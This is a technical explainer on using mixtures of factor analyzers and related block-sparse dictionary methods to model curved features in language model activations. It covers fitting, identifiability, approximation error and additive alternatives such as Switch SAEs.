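Component 1 places the point at 0.8 along its axis, even though the point is 1.0 above the centroid. The model's prior over coordinates is centered at zero, so it treats part of the displacement as noise. Tipping and Bishop point out that the posterior mean therefore doesn't give the most accurate reconstruction. Undoing this shrinkage would give (2, 1), the closest point on the line. The shrinkage is small when the variance along the axes is much larger than the noise variance.

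A component can also have most of the responsibility for a point that is closer to another component's centroid. The point (2, 4) is closer to the second centroid, but component 1 has 96% of the responsibility for it because the point lies on component 1's axis. The density there is very low under both components, but the responsibilities don't show this poor fit because they always sum to 1. Shafran and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their models, which still assign an activation unlike the training data to some component, with a high reconstruction error.

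### One round of expectation-maximisation

Placing a chart requires knowing which activations belong to it and where they lie along its axes, but both depend on where the chart is. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the model by alternating between estimating the memberships and positions from the current charts and updating the charts using those estimates.

The E-step holds the charts fixed. For every activation and component, it computes the responsibility rₖ, the posterior mean ẑₖ of the coordinates z, and the posterior average of zzᵀ, which is (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ + ẑₖẑₖᵀ. The first term accounts for the uncertainty about the coordinates.

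The M-step then updates the charts. For each component, it runs a linear regression of the activations on their local coordinates, with each activation weighted by its responsibility. The slopes become the new loadings and the intercept becomes the new centroid. With z̃ standing for z with an extra entry of 1, the update is

[Wₖ μₖ] = (Σᵢ rₖ(xᵢ) xᵢ E[z̃ᵢ]ᵀ)(Σᵢ rₖ(xᵢ) E[z̃ᵢz̃ᵢᵀ])⁻¹,

where i runs over the activations and E denotes the averages from the E-step. The new share πₖ is the average responsibility of component k. The new Ψ is the variance left over in each dimension after the regression.

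For the two components above, suppose that the data are the four points (1.8, 1), (1.8, −1), (1, 1.8) and (−1, 1.8). Component 1 has responsibilities of 0.94, 1.00, 0.06 and 0.00 for them. After one round:

- its centroid has moved from (2, 0) to (1.78, 0.01), closer to the points it covers;
- its loading has changed from (0, 1) to (−0.04, 0.97), leaning slightly in the direction in which the circle bends;
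- the noise variance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.13.

Component 2 changes in the mirror image of this, and both shares stay at ½. The log-likelihood per point rises from −2.40 to −1.99.

The slight lean comes from the third point, for which component 1 has only 6% of the responsibility. Tipping and Bishop suggest that this influence from neighbouring clusters smooths the axes, which may be why their mixture overfitted less than local PCA.

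EM never lowers the likelihood. *Automatic Differentiation in Mixture Models* (2018) notes that it also automatically keeps the shares summing to 1 and the covariance matrices valid. But EM may stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit even though a different arrangement of charts would. *Maximum likelihood estimation in constrained parameter spaces for mixtures of factor analyzers* (2013) also warns of singularities, where the likelihood becomes infinite. This can happen when a component with its own noise matrix shrinks onto a single point. Sharing Ψ largely prevents this, because reducing the noise for one component would reduce it for all of them and make the other components' points extremely improbable.

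EM can also be slow. *A Hybrid Mixture Approach for Clustering and Characterizing Cancer Data* (2025) reports slow convergence for a common variant, especially when there are fewer data points than dimensions. Language models have the opposite problem of too much data, since they can produce almost unlimited activations. With 100 million activations and 8,000 components, a single E-step over the full data would compute 800 billion responsibilities before the M-step could update any chart.

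### Gradient training and the choice of starting point

Shafran and colleagues instead trained their MFAs by gradient descent, which updates all the parameters after each small batch of activations. They minimised the average negative log-likelihood,

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log(Σₖ πₖN(xᵢ | μₖ, Cₖ)),

where B is the number of activations in the batch. No separate clustering step is needed during training, because this one loss determines the centroids, loadings, noise and shares together.

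The gradient still contains the responsibilities. Each activation pulls the centroid of component k by an amount proportional to

rₖ(x) Cₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ).

A component therefore learns almost entirely from the activations for which it is responsible. The factor Cₖ⁻¹ weakens the pull along the component's axes, where the model has more variance. In the example, the activation (1.8, 1.0) is 1.0 away from the first centroid along the axis and 0.2 perpendicular to it, but it pulls equally hard in both directions.

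The team trained 12 models, each on 100 million activations from the Pile. They trained three sizes (K = 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000) for each of two layers in Gemma and two in Llama. They set the initial centroids by running K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on a sample of 4 million activations. The shares started equal, the loadings random, and every noise variance at 1.

The starting point is important because a component that starts far from any data has little responsibility and so learns slowly. Shafran and colleagues compared K-means with two simpler ways of choosing the initial centroids, which were to select activations at random or to draw centroids from a normal distribution without using the data. They counted training as converged once the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between steps.

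| Initial centroids | Steps to convergence | Distance between final centroids (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected activations | 26,136 | 143.76 ± 106.18 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.26 ± 65.41 |
| Random numbers | 38,880 | 71.92 ± 10.33 |

Initializing the centroids with random numbers worked worst. Training took longest and often ended in a poor solution, with all the centroids at similar distances from one another. Starting from randomly selected activations made training converge fastest and left the centroids furthest apart, but the final likelihood was lower than with K-means. Wide spacing therefore doesn't guarantee a good fit, since it may only mean that some centroids started on unusual activations and stayed there.

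K-means gave the best likelihood, although the step count doesn't include the time K-means itself takes. Random selection is easier to scale, and the team suggests making it more reliable by redrawing centroids that start too close together. These differences also mean the boundaries between charts depend partly on the starting point, so a second training run might divide the same curve in different places.

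### Why single loadings have no fixed meaning

The data determine the subspace that a component's loadings span, but not the individual loadings. Let Q be any R × R rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ = I. Replacing W with WQ gives

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

Replacing W with WQ leaves the covariance unchanged, and therefore the likelihood, so we can't distinguish W from WQ with any amount of data. Q is the same arbitrary rotation that appears in Tipping and Bishop's solution.

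For example, suppose a component in three dimensions has the loadings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41, 0.71, 0) and (−1.41, 0.71, 0), which are no longer perpendicular. Both pairs describe the same flat ellipse of points, with variances of 4 and 1 along the first two dimensions. If the first dimension represented a film's genre and the second its age, each original loading would have a clear meaning, while each new one would mix genre and age.

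Plain gradient descent does not resolve this, because rotating the initial loadings rotates every later step in the same way, and the random initial values used by Shafran and colleagues are equally likely under any rotation. In an SAE, by contrast, rotating a group of directions usually changes how many latents are active, so training for sparsity helps to fix the individual directions.

Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole subspace as the unit of meaning. To interpret an activation's local coordinates, they asked whether its nearest neighbours within the component shared something that the most distant points lacked. This test is sound because distances between points on the chart do not depend on the rotation. They also labelled the two ends of individual loadings as semantic or syntactic. Those labels may describe real variation, but an equally good fit could have produced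 different loadings and so different labels.

There are two ways to deal with the ambiguity. The first is to adopt a convention, such as taking the eigenvectors of WWᵀ as axes, which orders them by variance as PCA does. These axes are reproducible when the variances differ, but they may not match concepts. The second is to use a single axis per component, which leaves only its sign arbitrary. That would suit a simple curve such as the one for the character count, but real activations also vary in ways unrelated to the curve.

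### The mixture as a dictionary

An MFA can also be written as a dictionary, which makes it easier to compare with an SAE. Shafran and colleagues put all the centroids and loadings side by side in one matrix,

A = [μ₁ | W₁ | μ₂ | W₂ | … | μ_K | W_K],

and reconstruct an activation as x ≈ A b(x). The vector b(x) contains, for each component, the responsibility rₖ followed by the R numbers rₖẑₖ. In the example with two components, A has the four columns (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and b(x) is (0.94, 0.75, 0.06, 0.08). Multiplying them gives (1.97, 0.87), as before.

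Each of the K components contributes one centroid and R loadings, so the dictionary has K(1 + R) columns. With K = 8,000 and R = 10, there are 8,000 centroids and 80,000 loadings, or 88,000 columns in total. The models range from 11,000 to 352,000 columns. By comparison, the largest SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained had 65,536 latents.

Most entries of b(x) are close to zero, even without a sparsity penalty, because squared distances add up over thousands of dimensions. One component therefore usually fits an activation far better than all the others and receives nearly all the responsibility, so only about 11 of the 88,000 columns have coefficients far from zero. Those 11 are always used together, whereas an SAE can combine any of its latents. The coefficients of the loadings can also be negative, so one loading can replace two one-sided latents.

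The restriction to sets is a disadvantage when an activation combines several features, such as a weekday, a language and a topic. A mixture needs one component that suits the whole combination, while an SAE can describe it by adding a latent for each feature.

### Choosing the number of components and axes

The fitting procedure does not determine K or R. Ghahramani and Hinton suggested trying several values and keeping those that give the best likelihood on held-out data. Ghahramani and Beal later introduced a method that determines both numbers from the data, described in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*. It does this by averaging over the possible parameter values instead of estimating a single set.

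*Adaptive Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Kaya and Salah, 2015) presents an algorithm that grows and then shrinks the model. It starts with one component that has one axis. In each round, it tries splitting the component that looks least like a Gaussian, and separately tries adding an axis to the component whose covariance fits worst. It keeps whichever change gives the shorter message length, which is the length of a description of the parameters plus the length of a description of the data given those parameters. When neither change helps, it removes components one at a time, then returns the best model it found.

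On 100 artificial data sets drawn from four overlapping Gaussians, this algorithm found the correct number of components 92 times, compared with 56 and 33 times for two earlier methods. It can cover a curve either by splitting a component, which adds another flat piece, or by adding an axis to a component, which extends that piece towards the curve's full linear span. The algorithm chooses between these using only the message length, so it doesn't consider whether a concept stays within a single component.

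Kaya and Salah's rule for removing components gives a rough check on the models trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The rule requires each component to be responsible for at least half as many data points as it has parameters. With shared noise, each component has 45,056 parameters for its centroid and ten loadings, so it would need about 22,500 activations. A training set of 100 million could then support at most about 4,400 components, fewer than the 8,000 and 32,000 in the larger models. But Kaya and Salah tested the rule on data with no more than 256 dimensions, and a component with fewer activations than the rule requires may still be easy to interpret.

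Another option is to stack mixtures. The local coordinates within each component often don't follow the normal distribution that an ordinary MFA assumes. In *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012) therefore trained an ordinary MFA, assigned each data point to its most probable component, and fitted a second, smaller MFA to each component's local coordinates.

Multiplying the loadings of the two layers turns a two-layer mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) into an ordinary MFA with more components. If a first-layer component has centroid μ and loadings W, and a second-layer component inside it has centroid m, the combined centroid is μ + Wm. All the second-layer components inside one first-layer component therefore lie in the same flat subspace and share the loadings W, which reduces the number of parameters.

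On small photographs of faces, the second layer raised the log-likelihood of test images from 1,185 to 1,202. An ordinary MFA with as many components, trained from a random start, reached 1,039, although it fitted the training images better than any other model. Adding a third layer raised the log-likelihood by only 5 more, and by less on most of the other data.

This design could help relate positions on separate charts, which share no coordinates. If one large component contained a whole curve, the small components inside it could follow the bends, and the large component's coordinates could relate their positions to each other. Tang and colleagues aimed for better densities and did not test this, and Shafran and colleagues used a single layer.

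## How many flat pieces does a curved feature need?

The number depends on how much error is acceptable and how many axes each piece has. Approximating a circle of radius 1 to within an error of 0.05 takes 37 centroids, six pieces with one axis each, or a single piece with two axes. A large number of components on one feature may therefore reflect the model's settings more than the feature's shape.

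### Lines around a circle

Cut a circle of radius 1 into N equal arcs and turn it so that one arc is centred on angle 0. The points of this arc are (cos θ, sin θ), with θ spread evenly from −h to h, where h = π/N. Their centroid is (sin h / h, 0), slightly inside the circle. Every point is at distance 1 from the circle's centre, so the mean squared distance from the points to their centroid is

1 − (sin h / h)².

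The best line for the arc passes vertically through the centroid. It reproduces sin θ exactly, which leaves only the variance of cos θ as error:

½ + sin(2h)/(4h) − (sin h / h)².

With eight arcs, h is 0.393 and (sin h / h)² is 0.94964. The squared error is 0.05036 for the centroid and 0.95016 − 0.94964 = 0.00052 for the line. The table gives the square roots of these errors and of the errors for 16 arcs.

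| Arcs | Error with centroids alone | Error with one line per arc |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| 16 | 0.113 | 0.0057 |

Doubling the number of arcs halves the error of the centroids and divides the error of the lines by four. For short arcs, the squared error is close to h²/3 for centroids and h⁴/45 for lines, so the errors are about 1.81/N and 1.47/N². Matching the error of the 16 lines would take about 316 centroids.

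### Surfaces and higher dimensions

When N pieces cover a manifold of intrinsic dimension d, the width of each piece shrinks only as N^(−1/d), because the pieces must divide up d directions. A point at distance r from the middle of a piece is about r from the centroid but only about κr²/2 from the tangent plane, where κ is the curvature. Squared error therefore falls as N^(−2/d) if each piece is approximated by its centroid and as N^(−4/d) if it is approximated by its tangent plane.

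Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, proved that the best possible errors fall at least this fast once N is large. K-flats is a version of K-means that fits flat pieces instead of points. At these rates, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^d times as many centroids or 10^(d/2) times as many flat pieces. These factors are 10 and about 3 for a curve, but a million and a thousand for a six-dimensional manifold.

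In *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets II*, Allard, Chen and Maggioni (2011) obtained the same rate for a version of local PCA that repeatedly splits the data into smaller cells. At level j there are about 2^(dj) cells, each about 2^(−j) wide, and the unsquared error is at most about 2^(−2j) times a constant that depends on curvature. They tested this on three curved surfaces in 50 dimensions, each with 10,000 points, and the error fell as predicted.

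With real images, however, the corrections from one level to the next stopped shrinking after a certain point. This happened with both 6,000 handwritten zeros and ones and 2,414 photographs of faces. Allard and colleagues took this as a sign that the images do not lie on a smooth manifold. The same check would work on a network's activations, although noise can also stop the error from falling.

### Curvature and frequency

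A line through a short piece of curve with length ℓ and curvature κ leaves a mean squared error of about κ²ℓ⁴/720. If activations occur with density p along the curve, the total error for a fixed number of pieces is lowest when

ℓ is proportional to p^(−1/5) κ^(−2/5).

Pieces should therefore be half as long where the curve bends 5.7 times as sharply, or where activations are 32 times as common. Neither curvature nor frequency is related to where one value of a concept ends and the next begins. Michaud and colleagues found a similar dependence on frequency and geometry in their model of how SAEs allocate latents.

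A small region of very high curvature barely raises the bound that Canas and colleagues proved, because the bound depends on curvature summed over the whole manifold, not on its maximum. But pieces of equal size approximate such a region poorly. Liao and Maggioni (2016), in *Adaptive Geometric Multiscale Approximations for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, compared an S-shaped surface with a Z-shaped one. Equal pieces worked well for the S, but the Z needed large pieces on its flat parts and small ones near its corners. Their algorithm finds such a partition by dividing pieces further wherever that would noticeably change the approximation.

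### Noise and sample size

Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction moves activations off the circle. With six one-axis pieces, the error from curvature is 0.04, so adding more pieces mostly reduces error that is already smaller than the noise. With 36 pieces, the spread along each arc is no larger than the noise, so PCA needs many activations to distinguish the curve's direction from a random one.

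The best size for a flat piece is therefore intermediate. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) derives bounds on the angle between the plane that local PCA finds and the true tangent plane. The best size depends on intrinsic dimension, curvature and noise, all of which can vary from one region to another. Noise and curvature together limit how accurately local PCA can recover the tangent plane, even at the best size.

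Using more pieces also means fitting each one to fewer activations. Canas and colleagues give an extreme example with two data points drawn at random from a 100-dimensional sphere of radius 1. A single centroid halfway between them has an expected squared distance of about 1.5 from a new point. Two centroids, one on each data point, fit the data perfectly, but their expected squared distance from a new point is about 2.

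Liao and Maggioni split the squared error of local PCA into a part due to curvature, which falls as the cells shrink, and a part due to having only n samples. With cells of width 2^(−j), the second part is at most of order j2^(j(d−2))/n. This bound grows quickly with j when d is 3 or more, so an intermediate cell size is best. For a curve (d = 1), it shrinks, because an error in the angle of a short piece moves its points only slightly, so the best cells are the finest that the data can support. This holds only while the cells are wider than the noise, since the proof assumes that every point in a cell is close to the cell's centre.

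### One piece can hold a whole circle

In all these calculations, each piece has as many axes as the feature has intrinsic dimensions. A single piece centred on the middle of the circle, with two axes in the circle's plane, reconstructs every point exactly. This requires storing three vectors, while eight one-axis pieces require 16 and still leave an error of 0.023. The single piece also provides one coordinate system for the whole circle.

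The same is true of any feature whose linear span has no more dimensions than a component has axes. A concept with v values has v average activations, which span at most v − 1 dimensions, so six axes are always enough for the averages of the seven weekdays. A component with ten axes, like those of Shafran and colleagues, could hold most of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku if the activations varied in few other ways.

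An MFA may still cut the circle up, because it is trained to maximise likelihood, not to minimise reconstruction error. A single Gaussian fitted to the noisy circle has an average log density of −2.15 in the plane, because it spreads much of its probability over the empty middle. Eight Gaussians, one fitted to each arc, reach at least −0.54. Cutting the circle up therefore improves the log likelihood by about 1.6 per activation, even though one component with two axes is enough for reconstruction.

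A penalty on parameters means that more data is needed before a mixture splits a curved feature into several pieces, but it does not prevent the split. Under the message-length rule of Kaya and Salah, a component with C parameters and m activations adds about (C/2)(ln(m/12) + 1) to the message length. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight ten-axis components with 45,056 parameters each would give a shorter message than a single component once about a million activations lie on the circle. With less data, the rule would keep the circle in one component.

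### When pieces are worth having

Flat pieces are useful when the dimension of a feature's linear span is much larger than its intrinsic dimension. One example is a set of pictures of a moving edge, each a row of very fine pixels that is white up to position t and black after it, with t spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number t determines each picture, but moving the edge changes different pixels each time, so the pictures span nearly as many dimensions as there are pixels.

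For these pictures, PCA with R axes leaves a mean squared error of

(1/π²)(1/(R+1)² + 1/(R+2)² + …),

which is about 1/(π²R). Now cut the range of t into N equal parts and run PCA on each. Within one part, the pictures differ only on a stretch of pixels 1/N as long, so the error is N times smaller, or about 1/(π²NR). Ten pieces with ten axes each leave an error of 0.00096, and a single flat subspace would need about 105 axes to match this.

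The ten pieces take about as much storage as the single subspace, with 110 vectors (ten centroids and 100 axes) compared with 106. But describing a picture's activation takes ten coordinates and the choice of a piece, instead of 105 coordinates. This shorter description is the main benefit of using pieces, and it can be easier to read.

Engineers who simulate fluids have the same problem with moving fronts. *Quadratic Approximation Manifold for Mitigating the Kolmogorov Barrier* (2022) notes that the unsquared error of the best R-dimensional subspace then falls only as R^(−1/2), as it does for the edge. To reach the same accuracy with fewer dimensions, engineers have tried piecewise flat models, among other methods. Another method, which *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) analyses, keeps one subspace but calculates most of its coordinates from a few free ones. On a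 rippled ring, the angle would be free and would determine the ripples. This keeps a single coordinate system and excludes the empty middle of the ring.

Some curves in language models may be closer to the edge than to the circle. Karkada and colleagues derived ripples from exponentially decaying co-occurrence, and the squared amplitudes of these ripples also fall as 1/n² when n is large. A concept with hundreds of ordered values could therefore span a very large number of dimensions. The averages for the 12 months, however, can span at most 11.

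### Trading components for axes

*Nonlinear Methods for Model Reduction* (Bonito, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) defines the library width d(R, N) as the smallest worst-case error that N flat pieces with R axes each can achieve on a given set of points. With N = 1 it measures how well one flat subspace fits the set, and with R = 0 it measures how well N points cover it.

The number of extra pieces needed to replace one axis depends on the set. For the edge, halving the number of axes roughly doubles the number of pieces needed. A solid cube with sides of length 1 needs far more. Dropping one axis while staying within 0.1 of every point takes five parallel slices, and dropping three takes at least 5³ = 125 pieces if the slices form a grid. Bonito and colleagues proved a general bound that is also exponential in the number of axes dropped. If the error of the best n-dimensional subspace falls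 as n^(−r), then pieces with R axes can match that rate, provided there are at least B^(n−R) of them.

For r = 1, their proof gives B a value of about 1.9 million. They call the bound "very pessimistic", partly because the proof uses the same axes for every piece, whatever the set's local shape. They also point out that dividing some sets into pieces does not help.

An MFA with a fixed number of parameters can have more components only if each has fewer axes. Fesl, Turan and Utschick (2023), in *Low-Rank Structured MMSE Channel Estimation with Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, count K(Rd + d + 2) parameters for K components with R axes each in d dimensions, when each component has one noise variance. Apart from the small 2K term, this is d numbers for each of the K(1 + R) vectors in the dictionary. A model with 8,000 components and ten axes per component has 88,000 vectors, which could instead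 form 44,000 components with one axis each or about 4,200 with 20.

The first alternative would follow simple curves closely but split them into many pieces. The second could fit more features within a single component, but each component would have more axes to interpret. Shafran and colleagues chose ten axes as a "practical tradeoff" between describing local variation and keeping training manageable. They used the same number for every component, so ten is not an estimate of any particular feature's dimension.

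### Why a low error is weak evidence

Canas and colleagues observe that any set containing the manifold has zero error and that enlarging a set never increases its error. The entire activation space therefore has zero error for every feature. Limiting the number of pieces and axes rules out this trivial solution, but many different solutions remain. Rotating the eight arcs by any angle around an evenly filled circle leaves the error unchanged, so a boundary between Tuesday and Wednesday gives the same error as one in the middle of Tuesday.

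How the error falls as pieces are added is more informative. Seven centroids leave an error of 0.26 on an evenly filled circle, and each additional centroid lowers it a little further. If the activations instead form seven tight clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays, seven centroids remove all the error except noise, and an eighth barely lowers it. If the error levelled off sharply at seven, that would therefore be evidence that the pieces match the days. Whether real components match concepts in this way is a separate question from how well they reconstruct activations.

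### What universal approximation does not promise

People often justify mixture models by saying that they can approximate any distribution. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation by Finite Mixtures of Continuous Density Functions That Vanish at Infinity*, call this a "folk theorem" whose exact meaning is usually unclear, and they prove several precise versions. One version covers every continuous probability density that fades to zero far from the origin. With enough components, a mixture can match any such density to within any chosen error at every point.

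The components in this theorem can be round Gaussians of different sizes, with no axes. Fesl and colleagues note that the result holds for MFAs with any number of axes, so it gives no reason to prefer ten axes to one, or local axes to plain centroids.

The theorem also describes a limit. It doesn't give the number of components needed for a particular accuracy, and it doesn't show that gradient descent or EM will find them from a finite sample. It also doesn't apply directly to activations that lie exactly on a curve, because a curve has no volume, so their distribution has no density in the surrounding space. Adding noise makes the theorem apply, but as the noise shrinks, the components have to become thinner and shorter to follow the curve.

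Even a perfect match to the density would not determine the pieces. Two mixtures can give almost the same density but divide a curve at different places, and so assign the same activation to different components. This matters because an interpretation depends on the individual components, and the theorem covers only their sum.

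## What happens when an activation carries several features at once?

An MFA models each activation with a single component, but one activation can carry many features. In a language model, the activation at the end of "on a Tuesday in March" may represent the day, the month, the language and the topic. Several newer designs keep the grouped axes of an MFA but sum the groups, as an SAE sums latents.

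### Choosing one piece or adding several

Bhalla and colleagues call their model of such activations the additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose that a network has M features and that the values of feature i lie on a manifold ℳᵢ. An activation is then

x = Σ mᵢ, with each mᵢ a point on ℳᵢ,

where the sum runs over S, the set of features that are active on that token. S contains only a few of the M features. Despite its name, the model is a sum. Each active feature contributes one point from its own manifold, and the activation is the total.

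An MFA is the special case in which S always has exactly one member, so it can generate a point on the Tuesday piece or a point on the March piece, but not their sum.

Adding every point on one manifold to every point on another produces a new shape, called their Minkowski sum. If the days of the week lie on one circle and the months on another, in a plane perpendicular to the first, then the activations that carry both lie on a torus. This torus has an intrinsic dimension of two but spans four dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods for finding manifolds assume there is only one. Such a method would recover the torus and miss the two circles. Methods that sort points into subspaces are similarly limited because they assume that each point belongs to exactly one subspace.

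### Counting the pieces

Suppose a model covers the weekdays with 7 pieces and the months with 12. If it can add pieces together, these 19 are enough for every combination of weekday and month, but if each combination needs its own component, the model needs 7 × 12 = 84. Including the 24 hours of the day raises the totals to 43 and 2,016.

The larger number of components also leaves less data for each. Out of a million activations that carry both a day and a month, an additive model can use about 143,000 to learn its Tuesday piece, while a mixture component for Tuesdays in March has about 12,000. The additive model can also represent a combination that never occurred in training.

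The figure of 84 assumes that each component holds one combination of weekday and month, but a component with several axes can hold more. Seven components, each centred on a weekday, could each have two axes for the circle of months. A single component with four axes could even hold both circles, but the data determine its loadings only up to a rotation, so nothing in the fitted component would separate the day from the month.

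This solution also stops working as the number of features grows. Ten axes can hold at most five circles, and a language model can combine different features on every token. If any four of 128 features can be active, a mixture with one component for each possible set would need 10,668,000 components, even if every component had enough axes for all four features. An additive model would need 128 groups of axes.

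### Why responsibilities do not help

An MFA gives every component a responsibility, so it might seem able to blend a Tuesday component with a March component. Suppose that Tuesday contributes (2, 0) and March contributes (0, 2), so an activation with both is (2, 2). Two components have these contributions as their centroids, with no axes, equal shares and a noise variance of 0.25. The activation is equally far from both, so each has a responsibility of ½, and the reconstruction is

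½(2, 0) + ½(0, 2) = (1, 1).

An even split of responsibility between the Tuesday and March components gives (1, 1), half of the true sum (2, 2). Reaching (2, 2) would take a weight of 1 on each component, but responsibilities must sum to 1 because they are probabilities of competing explanations. An even split therefore means that Tuesday and March are equally likely to have produced the activation alone, when both contributed to it.

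An even split is also unusual. If March's contribution is slightly stronger and the activation is (2, 2.3), the March component has 92% of the responsibility and the reconstruction is (0.17, 1.83). The reconstruction almost omits Tuesday, although Tuesday's contribution to the activation hasn't changed. Real mixtures are usually just as one-sided. When Fel and colleagues kept only the leading component of an MFA, reconstruction accuracy barely changed.

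Giving the components axes doesn't solve this, because each component in an MFA estimates its local coordinates as if it alone had produced the activation. For an activation at (2, 2), the Tuesday axis gives about (2, 0) and the March axis about (0, 2), so an equal average gives only about (1, 1). Fel and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that no weighted average of points from separate subspaces can reach the sum. This is true of two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, because an average of their points is never more than 1 from the origin, while their sums are 1.41 away. But a whole subspace extends without limit, so points farther out can average to the sum, as (4, 0) and (0, 4) average to (2, 2).

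Allowing only one active unit can also distort what the units learn. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, and two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together. The SAE with the lowest error has a latent that mixes the two features. For example, suppose the features are March and Tuesday, and each occurs alone 40% of the time and both occur together 20% of the time, always with strength 1. If the latents point exactly along the features, the mean squared error is 0.2, because the SAE loses one feature whenever both are present. Tilting the March latent 22.5 degrees towards Tuesday lowers the error to 0.12.

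### Mixtures of experts and Switch SAEs

A gate can select several parts of a model at once, and the model can then add their outputs. The idea of a gate comes from mixtures of experts, which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues introduced in 1991. They proposed training several networks, called experts, to each handle a separate share of the possible inputs.

Many large language models now contain layers of this kind, because running only a few experts on each token saves computation. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) gives the usual formula for such a layer:

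f(x) = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x).

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its score from the gate. The sum runs over the k experts with the highest scores. Like responsibilities, the scores are positive and sum to 1 over all the experts. But training only requires the weighted total to be right, so a large output can offset a small score.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, applied gating to SAEs. Their aim was to reduce cost, since a large SAE spends much of its training time comparing each activation with every latent. A Switch SAE divides its latents among N small TopK SAEs and sends each activation to only one of them:

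1. The router, a learned linear map followed by a softmax, gives each expert a probability pᵢ(x).
2. The expert with the highest probability, i*, encodes and decodes the activation with its own latents.
3. The model multiplies the result by pᵢ*(x) and adds an offset that all experts share.

The multiplication in the last step lets training improve the router, because the choice of an expert has no useful gradient of its own. Another loss term encourages the router to send the same number of activations to each expert.

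A Switch SAE therefore sends each activation to one expert and represents it as a sum of that expert's latents. If the router sends text about March to one expert and text about April to another, both experts need latents for Tuesday, which can occur in either month. If the router divides activations equally among 64 experts, each receives about 1.6% of them, so any feature present in a larger share of activations has to be represented in more than one expert.

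Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and counted duplicate latents, defined as those whose direction had a cosine above 0.9 with that of another latent. Ordinary TopK SAEs had almost none, but 5 to 10% of the latents in Switch SAEs were duplicates. The researchers' explanation is that features can't be sorted into groups that never occur together. Duplicates help explain why a Switch SAE reconstructed activations slightly worse than a TopK SAE with the same total number of latents. With the same computation per activation, however, a Switch SAE could have up to eight times as many latents, and it then did better.

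*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) addresses the duplicates by using several experts for each activation. This brings the design closer to a sum, but each expert is still a dictionary of single directions, so a curved feature can be tiled by many directions within one expert.

### SMixAE and block-sparse featurisers

If an expert is small enough, it can represent one curved feature instead of a share of the data. Francel took this approach in *SMixAE: Towards Unsupervised Manifold Discovery in Language Models* (2026). According to Fel and colleagues, SMixAE processes an activation as follows:

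1. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds an offset and applies a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones.
2. It cuts the resulting list of numbers into groups, one for each expert.
3. It maps each group to a few local coordinates, which form the expert's bottleneck.
4. It keeps the experts whose coordinates have the largest norms. The norm is the length of the list of coordinates treated as a vector, and the comparison runs over a whole batch of activations.
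5. It converts the remaining coordinates back into an activation, using one matrix for each expert and a decoder that all experts share.

Fel and colleagues' own models, block-sparse featurisers, are simpler. Feature g contributes z_g D_g, where the rows of D_g are the b axes of its block and z_g holds the b local coordinates. The reconstruction is the sum of these contributions over the active blocks.

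The team derived this design from a probability model. Each feature is present with probability q, and when it is present its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. Some noise with variance σ² is then added to the total. Given an activation, the most probable coordinates are those that minimise

½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks),

with λ = σ² ln(V(1 − q)/q), where V is the volume of the ball. For two-dimensional blocks with R = 1, q = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, λ is 0.057. Switching on a block is then worthwhile only if it explains a contribution at least 0.34 long.

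The penalty depends on how many blocks are in use, regardless of how many coordinates are in use inside each one. An SAE can lower its penalty by adding directions around a circle, but the penalty for a block is the same at every angle, so dividing up the circle does not reduce it.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large dictionary. Fel and colleagues therefore built three approximations, which share the same kind of decoder but compute the coordinates differently:

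- The vanilla version learns a separate linear encoder and keeps the k blocks of largest norm.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k largest blocks, but its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, up to a single scale factor, and the axes within each block are perpendicular.
- The group lasso version has no fixed k. It shortens every block's coordinates by a learned threshold θ and switches off any block whose norm is below θ.

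Suppose an activation has the coordinates (0.6, −0.8) in a weekday block, (1.2, 0.5) in a month block and (0.1, 0.2) in a topic block. The norms are 1.0, 1.3 and 0.22. With k = 2, the vanilla and Grassmannian versions leave the weekday and month coordinates unchanged and set the topic coordinates to zero. With θ = 0.3, the group lasso version also sets the topic coordinates to zero, and it shortens the weekday coordinates to (0.42, −0.56). Their angle is unchanged, so they still indicate the same day. Moving from Tuesday to Wednesday would change the angle but not the norm, so the weekday block would stay active.

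Coordinates in a block can be negative. If a ReLU removed the negative values, a block with two perpendicular axes would cover only a quarter of its plane. As in an MFA, rotating the axes within a block doesn't change what the block can represent, so Fel and colleagues run PCA on a block's contributions before interpreting its coordinates.

A block is a flat subspace through the origin, whereas a chart has its own centre. A circle centred on the origin therefore fits in a block with two axes, but a circle shifted out of its own plane needs three. Norms are also less reliable for telling whether a feature is present when its manifold passes close to the origin, because a feature with a value near zero looks the same as an absent one.

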